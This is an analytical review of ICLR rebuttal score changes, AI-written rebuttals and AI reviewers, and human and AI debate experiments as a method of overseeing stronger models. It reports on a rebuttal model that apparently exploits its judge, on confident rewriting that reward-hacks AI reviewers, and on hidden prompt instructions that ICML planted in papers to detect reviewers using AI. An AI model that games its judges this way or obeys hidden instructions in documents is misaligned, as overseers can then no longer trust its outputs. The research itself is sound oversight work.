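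Revisions to low scores produced most of this change. Arbuzov and colleagues took the first-round scores and updated only those at least 1.5 points below the paper's other reviews to their final values, which raised the correlation to 0.29. Updating only the scores level with or above the others left it at 0.14.

The increase was also concentrated on papers that ICLR went on to accept. A higher score helps a paper get accepted, so accepted papers would have more raised scores even if reviewers had raised them at random. The pattern is therefore not enough to conclude that reviewers had discovered which papers were good.

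### Replaying the score changes without new information

Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated what would happen if score changes depended only on the first scores. In their model, each paper has a quality s, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. A reviewer reads x = s + e, where e has variance v, and records x on ICLR's rating scale. Two readings of the same paper have a correlation of 1/(1 + v). For the 8,541 papers from 2025 that reached a decision, the best fit was v = 5.08, which gives a correlation of 0.16 before rounding to the rating scale.

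The replay works as follows:

1. Generate 40,000 papers with known quality, and give each a set of first-round scores.
2. For each score, randomly pick a real ICLR review that had the same first score and was about as far from its co-reviewers' mean, and copy its final score.
3. Rank the papers by mean score before and after these changes, and accept the top 32 percent each time.
4. Count how many of the accepted papers belong there, meaning that they are also in the top 32 percent by quality.

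| | Correlation before | Correlation after | Top 32% replaced | Belong before | Belong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 replay | 0.17 | 0.27 | 19.1% | 62.8% | 59.6% |
| 2024 actual | 0.17 | 0.33 | 23.3% | unknown | unknown |
| 2025 replay | 0.15 | 0.26 | 21.1% | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| 2025 actual | 0.15 | 0.33 | 26.1% | unknown | unknown |

Agreement increased a lot, but selection got worse. In the 2025 replay, 32.5 percent of the papers that entered the top group belonged there, compared with 49.5 percent of the papers they displaced. That is only slightly more than the 32 percent expected from picking papers at random, since 32 percent of all papers belong in the top group by definition. With 21.1 percent of the list replaced, the share of selected papers that belonged there fell by about 3.6 percentage points (0.211 × (49.5 − 32.5)).

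It would have been surprising if the replay had improved selection, because in this model the mean of the first scores is already close to the best available guide to quality. The replay changes those scores using only the scores themselves and a random draw, which adds noise but no information about the paper. It does show how large the loss in selection quality could be, and that more than half of the observed rise in agreement could occur without anyone learning anything.

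The random draw is also the most questionable assumption. About half of the lone low reviewers at ICLR raised their scores, and the replay in effect picks them at random. In reality, they may have been mainly the reviewers whose objections the author had answered. If so, the replay treats corrections as noise. For selection to be no worse than before, about half of the papers that rebuttals brought in would have to belong, rather than a third, assuming they displaced the same papers as in the replay. We can't tell from public scores whether real rebuttals do that well.

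Real reviewers also agreed more at the end than the replay predicts, with a correlation of 0.33 rather than 0.26. The replay draws each reviewer's change separately, so this gap suggests that something moved each paper's reviewers together. It could have been a convincing rebuttal or an improvement to the paper, but it could also have been an area chair pressing for consensus. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* notes that area chairs often encourage agreement, and that its data can't isolate the influence of co-reviewers without a comparison group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews.

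Another limitation is that the model defines quality as whatever independent reviewers of a paper have in common, including shared tastes and mistakes. If only one reviewer in ten would notice a broken proof, the model treats that reviewer's low score as an error, and the paper may still belong on the accepted list. The replay therefore measures whether selection is consistent, and can't show how often discussion leads reviewers to disregard a real flaw.

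Arbuzov and colleagues recommend that ICLR run a two-committee experiment that follows papers through rebuttal and discussion. Because scores change so much at ICLR, the result should be clearer than at NeurIPS. If reviewers' agreement doubles because they have learned more about the papers, the two committees' final scores should agree much better than their first scores did. If reviewers are mostly aligning with their own panel, the two committees should agree no better than before, and perhaps slightly worse.

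## AI-written rebuttals and AI reviewers

Authors can now have a language model write their rebuttal, and reviewers can have one read it. If both do, one model argues to another, as in AI debate but without an opponent. In either role, a model could help correct mistakes, or it could just make judges easier to persuade.

### A model trained to write rebuttals

He, Lyu and Fung (2026), in *Dancing in Chains*, trained a language model called RebuttalAgent to answer reviewers' objections. They treat a rebuttal as an exercise in strategic persuasion rather than a simple technical debate. For each objection, the model works in three steps:

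1. It builds a profile of the reviewer (likely verdict, attitude, main concern and expertise) and classifies the objection.
2. It plans a response that suits this profile.
3. It writes the response, using passages of the paper that a search step has picked out as relevant.

He and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it on about 70,000 examples written by larger models. They left out objections that called for new experiments, so that the model wouldn't learn to invent results. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same objection and learns to favour those with a higher reward:

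reward = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × response + 0.3 × diversity

A program checks the format. The model from the first training stage grades the other three parts, so RebuttalAgent is trained on grades from an earlier version of itself.

To evaluate RebuttalAgent, He and colleagues trained another model, Rebuttal-RM, to score answers from 0 to 10 for attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness. RebuttalAgent averaged 9.42, compared with 9.21 for OpenAI's o3 and 7.96 for Qwen3-8B without the extra training. Human annotators with reviewing experience rated answers to 100 objections without knowing which model had written them. They put the three models in the same order, at 9.57, 9.26 and 8.50. But when GPT-5 scored the answers, o3 got 8.64 and RebuttalAgent 7.83.

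### What the scores leave out

None of these scores measures whether an answer is true. Persuasiveness includes how well the evidence supports the argument, but Rebuttal-RM receives only the passages that the search step found, so it can't check a claim against the rest of the paper. Constructiveness includes commitments to revise, which a model can make whether or not anyone keeps them. The diversity prompt tells the grader to ignore technical correctness. The reasoning prompt does penalise hallucinations, but it treats a reference analysis as the truth. He and colleagues report no measure of whether the reviewer's objection was right or whether the paper improved.

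One example shows why this is a problem. A reviewer doubted that a planning method could find its goal when rewards are rare, because it would have no gradient to follow. Without the three-step framework, the model replied that the method's results were good. With the framework, it first agreed that the concern was valid, then explained that a smoothing step makes small gradients usable. The second answer is more persuasive and may be correct, but only an experiment without the smoothing step could show whether smoothing is why the method works.

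He et al. used persuasion as a sign of quality in some of the training data for Rebuttal-RM. They selected real author responses as high-quality examples if the reviewer later raised the score, then rated the responses by hand. At ICLR, though, reviewers often raise scores for reasons other than a correct answer.

He et al. also trained a version of RebuttalAgent with Rebuttal-RM's scores as the reward. Rebuttal-RM gave it the highest average of any version, 9.45, but the human annotators gave it only 8.96, below o3's average. A version trained with rewards from GPT-4.1 averaged 9.35 from Rebuttal-RM and 9.59 from the annotators. The human ratings cover only 100 objections, but this is the pattern to expect from judge exploitation, where an advocate learns to get high scores from one particular judge.

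### Damaged rebuttals before an AI judge

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, tested how an AI judge responds when its evidence is made worse. They gave GPT-4o 508 papers that ICLR accepted in 2024, along with their reviews and rebuttals, and had it score each paper from 1 to 10 as the area chair. They then altered one item at a time. For the rebuttal, they made the tone hostile, removed answers to the main objections, or made the text unclear. They tested each change with three judge prompts.

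| What they altered | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Rebuttal: hostile, incomplete or unclear | +0.07 to +0.17 |
| Paper: exaggerated, missing technical details or badly written | +0.06 to +0.48 |
| Reviews: hostile tone or false criticisms | +0.06 to +0.42 |
| Reviews: a positive verdict changed to "strong reject" | −0.01 to −1.65 |

Damaged rebuttals raised the score slightly, when they should have lowered it. GPT-4o may favor rude or evasive authors, or it may prefer its own wording, since it wrote the altered texts as well as judging them. A preference for its own wording would explain why almost every alteration raised the score, including false criticisms of the paper. Scoring a neutral rewrite by GPT-4o, with nothing made worse, would distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, leaving the main objections unanswered did not lower the score.

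Only a change to a reviewer's verdict could lower the score a lot. It lowered the score by 1.65 points with one prompt but hardly moved it with another. An AI area chair that follows verdicts more closely than arguments would be a poor check on reviewers who agree only because they conformed to each other.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but more recent models have a similar weakness. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a test on 60 papers, each with five numbers in the text that contradicted the rest of the paper. More than 90% of each AI reviewer's reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores fell only slightly. A reviewer may copy a number into the summary without noticing that it's wrong. Deleting the five numbers lowered scores by no more than the usual difference between two reviews of the same paper.

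### Confident wording

A rebuttal can change a judge's mind through its content or its wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tried to isolate the wording by rewriting whole papers rather than rebuttals. They took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions and had two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrite each one along six dimensions of style, in a stronger and a milder version. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10. These are the average changes from the original:

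| Dimension | Stronger version | Milder version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

For the first dimension, the stronger version was 13 percentage points more likely than the milder one to score 6 or higher, which is roughly a recommendation to accept.

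Li and colleagues also tried a strict prompt, which told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. It lowered the average score by 1.36 points but didn't consistently make reviewers less sensitive to style. The score gap between the two versions that differed in emphasis on the evidence grew from 0.46 points to 0.72.

In another test, the rewriting models strengthened all six dimensions at once. With GPT-5.5, the average gain was close to zero. With Opus 4.8, papers in the lowest band of human scores gained 0.47 points, while those in the 6-to-7 band gained 0.22. A rewrite that helps weak papers at least as much as strong ones persuades the judge without helping it tell strong papers from weak ones.

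In the test closest to a rebuttal, the rewriting model saw a review of its first rewrite and was asked to address the weaknesses. The resulting papers scored no higher than papers it rewrote twice without seeing a review. So the higher scores seem to have come from more rewriting rather than answering the objections.

The rewrites may have changed some of the content. Li and colleagues told the models to preserve results and meaning, but their automatic checks covered only structural features such as citations, equations and code. If a paper has a strong comparison in an appendix, a reviewer may also be right to give it more weight once the rewritten text highlights it.

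Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, made narrower changes with similar results. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, then checked how well each version matched the original in meaning, terminology and facts. All six AI reviewers preferred the confident version, giving it the higher score 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the hedged one. For 21 percent of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the hedged one, while the reverse was true for 2.8 percent. Differences between native and non-native styles of English had little effect.

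Most of this preference came from a penalty for hedging. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The hedged versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals, so the penalty for ordinary caution is probably smaller. But a judge with this habit puts candid advocates at a disadvantage, because an author who admits that a result may not generalise loses points to one who reports the same result without the caveat.

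An AI judge that agrees with human reviewers can still be swayed by confident wording. Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording, but its scores matched human reviewers' scores best, slightly better than human reviewers' scores matched each other. A developer who tested judges only on ordinary papers would have picked the one most swayed by confident wording.

### AI authors and AI reviewers

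*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) used AI models as both authors and reviewers. The study took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, had models write another 100 on the same topics, and had AI reviewers assess all 200. In a later revision of the study, GPT-5.5 gave the AI-written papers an average score of 5.77 and the human-written ones 5.44. Two other reviewing models also favoured the AI-written papers. Across the three reviewing models, acceptance rates were 9 to 24 percentage points higher for AI-written papers.

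The experiments in the AI-written papers were never run. To save money, Li and colleagues had the model predict the results, and they capped each claimed improvement at the size of the one in the matching human paper. The AI reviewers accepted 56 to 71 percent of these papers. That wasn't necessarily careless, because nobody could tell from the text alone that the results were invented. A judge who sees only what an advocate chooses to write also can't tell whether there is real evidence behind it.

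The evidence that people disagree with the AI reviewers is weaker. Two human annotators judged each of the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers most favoured the AI-written paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7 percent) and the AI-written one in 10 (33.3 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the most extreme pairs also guarantees some disagreement, because part of any extreme score gap is noise that a second judge won't repeat.

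Li and colleagues also had a model revise low-scoring papers in response to the AI reviews, and scores rose by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. For 22 revised papers, the researchers examined objections that appeared in the first reviews but not in the second. They set aside 56 that rewording could not have fixed, such as requests for new baselines. The revisions had addressed only 81 of the other 174, so more than half had disappeared without an answer. The revised text may have distracted the reviewer, or a new review may raise different points each time. Either would help an author get a paper accepted as much as a correction would.

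The reviewing system in *LLM-REVal* builds on *AgentReview*, a 2024 simulation by Jin and colleagues in which language models play the reviewers, authors and area chairs. Rebuttals had little effect on decisions in that simulation, which Jin and colleagues suggested might be due to anchoring. But simulated authors can't run new experiments, so their rebuttals may not have justified changing many decisions. Anchoring also fits poorly with later tests in which AI referees gave way to confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence. *AgentReview* showed early on that researchers could simulate the whole review process, but it provides little evidence about why human reviewers keep their scores.

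### AI use among human reviewers

People still submit the reviews at real conferences, but many of them use AI. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21 percent of ICLR 2026 reviews were almost entirely AI-generated. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) classes 15,899 of 75,800 ICLR reviews, also 21 percent, as fully AI-generated. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that AI-generated reviews have a narrower range of scores and don't distinguish good papers from bad.

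*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at ICML 2026 that tested how rules on AI affect reviewing. One policy banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to evaluate the paper or draft the review. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the researchers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. ICML accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of those under the permissive policy, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6.

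The researchers also randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who were willing to work under either one. On 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, scores from reviewers under the permissive policy were 0.002 points higher, with a 95 percent interval from −0.067 to 0.071. These reviewers also wrote slightly longer reviews.

The trial randomized the policy, not the use of AI, so we can't conclude from it that AI use has no effect on scores. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban (165 of 732) said they had used a language model, compared with 91.5 percent of those under the permissive policy. ICML had tried to enforce the ban by hiding instructions in the papers for language models to insert certain phrases into reviews. This flagged only about 1.5 percent of reviews under the ban.

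If the policy affects scores only by changing who uses AI, then

effect of the policy = effect of using AI × difference in AI use between the groups

The survey suggests a difference in AI use of 69 percentage points. Dividing the ends of the interval by 0.69 gives an effect on scores of at most about 0.1 points in either direction. But Kim and colleagues also ran a text detector on some of the reviews. It classed 48.2 percent as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban and 35.4 percent among those assigned to the permissive policy, a difference of only 13 points. Dividing by 0.13 instead allows an effect of about half a point, which would matter a lot on a six-point scale. The survey counts any use, including help with reading, whereas the detector picks up only AI text in the review itself. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that light assistance changes scores much,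 but it provides little evidence about reviews that a model largely wrote.

The comparison also misses the effect of reviewers who would have used AI in the same way under both policies. If 10 percent of reviewers handed the whole judgment to a model regardless of policy, they would be equally common in both groups, and their effect on scores would cancel out, however large it was. In the survey, 36.5 percent of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited.

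Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 15.3 percent said they had used a language model to understand, evaluate or respond to authors' rebuttals, a use the policy didn't mention. So did 12.5 percent of the area chairs who used AI and described how. At least some authors' arguments therefore already go through an AI model before a person judges them.

There is much less evidence about authors' use of AI. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many real rebuttals AI has written, or of whether those rebuttals raise scores more often than others. Running an AI detector on ICLR's public rebuttals would give a rough estimate of how many there are, but it wouldn't settle whether AI helps raise scores, because authors who use AI may differ from other authors in their English, their experience or the strength of their papers. A conference could test this by offering an AI writing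 tool to a random half of its authors and comparing the final scores of both halves. To find out whether the tool helped to correct reviewers or only to persuade them, the conference would also need a second committee to judge the same papers without seeing the rebuttals.

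## Debate experiments in which the right answer is known

Debate experiments use questions with known answers, such as what happens in a story or whether a medical claim is true. If researchers record each judge's answer before the debate, they can measure the correction rate c and the misleading rate m, which nobody can do for conference reviews. Most early experiments did not record these initial answers and compared only final accuracy, which shows the net effect of c and m.

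### Early experiments with stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. They narrowed the choices for each question to the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, then hired writers to argue for each. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and they could attach up to three quotations from the story. The judges were online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. The quotations raised accuracy, but it was highest when judges did not also see the arguments.

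The writers in that experiment never answered each other, which might explain why their arguments didn't help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counterarguments. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes per judgment. After both rounds, judges chose the right answer 72.2 percent of the time with arguments and 74.8 percent without them. When the payment rules gave unsure judges more reason to abstain, the figures were 64.7 and 66.7 percent. Neither difference was significant, but with only 16 judges the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

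In both experiments, judges could open the story and look for the answer themselves. Michael and colleagues showed judges only the passages that the experts quoted, and their judges did better with two debaters than with one consultant. Khan, Hughes and colleagues also hid the text but used language models as debaters (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Their human judges chose the right answer up to 88 percent of the time.

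*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. Carro and colleagues report that when the judge in this study could see everything the debaters saw, debate did little better than letting the judge answer alone, and could do worse if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

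The judge in these experiments cannot see the text and needs quotations from it to answer. Two opposing debaters will between them quote the evidence for both sides, while a consultant quotes the evidence for only one. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from finding evidence rather than exposing bad arguments. The distinction matters for oversight because a person supervising a capable AI system may have every relevant file and still be unable to tell whether the system's answer is right.

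### Judges whose first answer is on record

Carro and colleagues ran the experiment that best fits the bookkeeping of c and m. They chose ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and images of black holes. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, plus ten pairs of more specific ones. One general pair was about whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. A specific pair under it was about US policy in the 1970s. In one statement, the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. In the other, it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

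The 507 human judges first chose a general statement, which sorted them into roughly equal groups with true and false beliefs. They then chose a specific statement and rated their confidence, and answered again after reading a debate or questioning a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, played the debaters and the consultant, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person judged only one case.

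Of the 92 judges who answered a question, read a debate and then answered the question again, 38 were right at first. Counts calculated from the published percentages show that the debate corrected 19 of the 54 who were wrong and misled 4 of the 38 who were right. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028 after adjusting for multiple tests). Consultancy corrected 16 of 39 wrong judges but misled 18 of 41 right ones, and accuracy fell from 51.25 to 48.75 percent.

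In the debate group, 35 percent of judges who started with the wrong answer changed it, compared with only 11 percent of those who started with the right one. The group's initial accuracy was below chance, so it might have risen even if judges had simply guessed again, but guessing again would have changed right and wrong answers at the same rate.

Two more groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion. Their answers from just before the discussion can be pooled with the first group's, because they had not yet talked to anyone else. Across all three groups, 58 of the 167 judges who were wrong before the debate (35 percent) were right after it, and 25 of the 157 who were right (16 percent) became wrong. Accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. This 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of the benefit of debate than the first group's 16 points.

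Judges with a false general belief gained 24 points in the first group, compared with 9 points for those with a true one, because more of them were wrong to begin with. Debate corrected wrong answers at similar rates, 36 percent among judges with a false general belief and 33 percent among the others.

Consultancy also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, but only from 58 to 68 after debate.

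The false side was probably easier to beat because Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently from its general statement. The debater for the false claim about US policy therefore had to maintain that reliable supersonic airliners didn't exist, while its opponent could point to Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976. An AI system free to choose its own falsehood would pick one that is harder to check, so m could be higher against a real deceiver.

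### Judges with strong opinions

Few people have strong feelings about mirror molecules, so a judge will probably start out neutral in a debate about them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that a debate judge should ideally be neutral at the start and not know which side the untrusted model favours. Real overseers often won't meet that standard, since people tend to accept evidence that supports what they already believe.

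Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm opinions. The judges were 34 Americans with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. They assessed claims from a set of 121, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reliable and unreliable web pages that the judges couldn't consult. Judges could ask questions in either format.

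Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies. The table compares these results with those of the earlier experiment, including all three of its debate groups.

| Human judges | Wrong judges corrected (c) | Right judges misled (m) | Accuracy | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) | 48.5% → 58.6% | 69% |
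| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 48% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 75% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 60% |

In both studies, consultants corrected wrong judges at least as often as debates did. Debate did better because it misled far fewer of the judges who were already right. In a debate, the opponent points out what is wrong with the case against the right answer, while a judge who hears only that case has nobody to do this.

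The last column shows the break-even point, c/(c + m). Debate lowers accuracy if the share of judges who are right at first is above this point. At the rates in the table, debate would raise the accuracy of a group of human judges if 60 percent of them started out right, and lower it if 80 percent did. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because c and m will change with the questions and the judges. But an experiment with judges who start near 50 percent can easily make debate look more useful than it would be for well-informed judges.

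Rahman and colleagues also report separately on the cases in which the consultant argued against the judge's first answer. Among judges who were initially wrong, 62 of 83 (75 percent) switched to the right answer, while among those who were initially right, 71 of 140 (51 percent) switched to the wrong one. The judges could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but not well enough to keep accuracy in these cases from falling from 62.8 to 58.7 percent.

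A reviewer who recommended rejection and then reads the rebuttal is in a similar position. Reviewers know their field and can read the paper, so they are surely harder to persuade than these judges were. But if rebuttals changed the minds of wrong reviewers only one and a half times as often as right ones, they would improve these reviewers' judgments overall only if fewer than about 60 percent had been right to recommend rejection.

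Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The abstract reports benefits of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare final accuracy after debate with that after consultancy. Most of the gap between these figures comes from consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' by 5. When a consultant argued for a falsehood against a judge who was right, 61 percent of mainstream judges gave in, compared with 39 percent of sceptics. The sceptics may simply have been warier of an AI adviser.

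Rahman and colleagues didn't randomly assign judges to the two methods. They ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Both this selection and the judges' earlier practice could have lowered m in the debates. The other study used different people for each method and found an even larger difference in m, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

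### AI judges

If AI models could judge debates reliably, developers could run far more debates than people have time to read. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models. These are the results for the five proprietary models when nobody had told them what to believe, with counts again calculated from the published percentages.

| AI judge | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Right answers lost (m) | Accuracy |
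|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) | 92.9% → 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) | 91.8% → 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) | 86.4% → 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) | 85.3% → 78.9% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant, though the loss for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.068). The models started out far more accurate than people, presumably because the facts were in their training data, so they had few wrong answers to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected nearly two thirds of its wrong answers and lost only one in sixteen of its right ones, but its accuracy didn't improve. Claude Sonnet 4 lost a smaller share of its right answers than the human judges did, but its accuracy fell while theirs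 rose.

Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4 to 76.6 percent, a slightly worse result than with debate. An experiment that compared only final accuracy would have ranked debate above consultancy, even though the judge was more accurate without either.

Small open models did badly as judges. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, and much of the problem was the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7 percent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27.3 percent when it came second. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar gap. Order effects this large mean that the content of the arguments barely affects the judge's verdict. Anyone can easily test for them by swapping the order of the two sides.

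To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. When told to hold the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent accuracy after debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7 to 5.6 percent, abandoning 28 of the 33 answers it had got right. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 abandoned only 2 of 168 right answers, so it was probably playing the role it had been given. The instructions asked models to answer from the assigned perspective but also allowed them to revise it for strong reasons, and the paper acknowledges that models may have interpreted the two requests as contradictory. These figures therefore don't show how an AI model with a sincere false belief would respond.

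Rahman and colleagues found AI judges more promising. After debates about COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time, about as often as the human judges. Its accuracy reached 78.5 percent when the researchers gave both it and the debaters the background and opinions of one of the human judges. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was right 70.7 percent of the time after debate, 19 percentage points more than after consultancy.

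### When a critic helps

In the studies so far, researchers assigned one side to argue for a falsehood. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a format closer to ordinary reviewing. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

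The problems were 976 programming tasks, with hidden tests to check the solutions, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, so the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see. The researchers scored the judge by macro F1, as Gao and colleagues did with their model of ACL reviewers.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro F1 with a critic |
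|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first three gains were significant and the other two changes were not. In those three pairs, the critic also cut the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more correct ones. This is valuable if developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake.

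Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic was no better at this than the judge working from the solution alone. The judges in those pairs also checked less when there was a critic. The gpt-oss judge had verified the solution itself in 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31 percent with one. With a critic, it tended to summarize the two speakers and pick a side instead.

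The study can't show whether both conditions are necessary, because it has only five pairs and both conditions fail in the same two. A further test supports the first condition. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, the benefit of the critic shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's score with a critic stayed the same, while its score without one rose. The benefit also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. With the original judge, a simpler prompt reduced it from 14.0 points to 7.3.

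For the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening verdict did as well as judges who read the full debate, and they reached the same decision in 94 to 99 percent of cases. The proposer's reply to the criticism, which corresponds to a rebuttal, hardly ever changed the outcome.

These results provide little evidence about dishonest critics. The critic could choose its side, so it usually argued for what it had concluded. In the successful pairs, judges with a critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own score, which suggests that they mostly adopted its conclusions. That works well when the critic is trying to be right, but the experiment did not test a critic that was trying to deceive.

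### Why the results conflict

| Study | Judges | Questions | What the advocates had that the judge lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both studies | People with little time | Stories | Time to read the story | No gain from arguments |
| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | Mostly people | Stories | The story | Debate helped |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker AI models | Several kinds, including code and mathematics | Often only greater ability | Small or mixed effects |
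| Rahman and colleagues | People and AI models | COVID-19 claims | Web sources | Debate helped |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Science and technology | Broad knowledge | Debate helped |
| Carro and colleagues | AI models | Science and technology | Little, for the stronger judges | From a gain of 6 points to a loss of 25 |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker AI models | Code and puzzles | Greater ability, in some pairs | Gains in three of five pairs |

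Most of the results in this table fit the idea that debate helps when the debaters can supply information that the judge lacks and can use. Lay people didn't know about mirror molecules, and a debater could tell them. Claude Sonnet 4 could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate mainly gave it arguments against its correct answers. Gemma-3-4B lacked a lot of information but couldn't use what the debaters said.

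Judges in the two studies by Parrish and colleagues gained nothing from the arguments, even though they had too little time to read the stories properly, perhaps because they already did well without arguments. In the two-turn study, they were right about 75 percent of the time without arguments, or about 81 percent excluding abstentions. If we borrow c and m from the later human experiments, the break-even point is between 69 and 75 percent, so we would expect no gain or a small loss, which is what happened. This is only a consistency check, since the rates come from other people and other questions. But it suggests that the early failures and the later successes needn't contradict each other, because the judges in the later experiments knew less at the start.

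The choice of comparison also affects how good debate looks. Debate outperforms a consultant that must defend a wrong answer half the time more easily than it outperforms a judge who works alone. Elasky and colleagues let their lone proposer defend an answer it had chosen itself, which is a fairer test of what a second speaker adds. Neither of the studies that recorded people's first answers had a control group that looked at the question again without hearing any arguments.

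### Panels of judges

A conference asks several people to judge each paper, and an AI developer could likewise use several judges for each debate. Carro and colleagues tested this in two ways, by counting the judges' votes and by letting the judges talk.

To test voting, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. This was the most accurate method they tried with people, but it was right in just 2 more of the 72 groups than simple voting.

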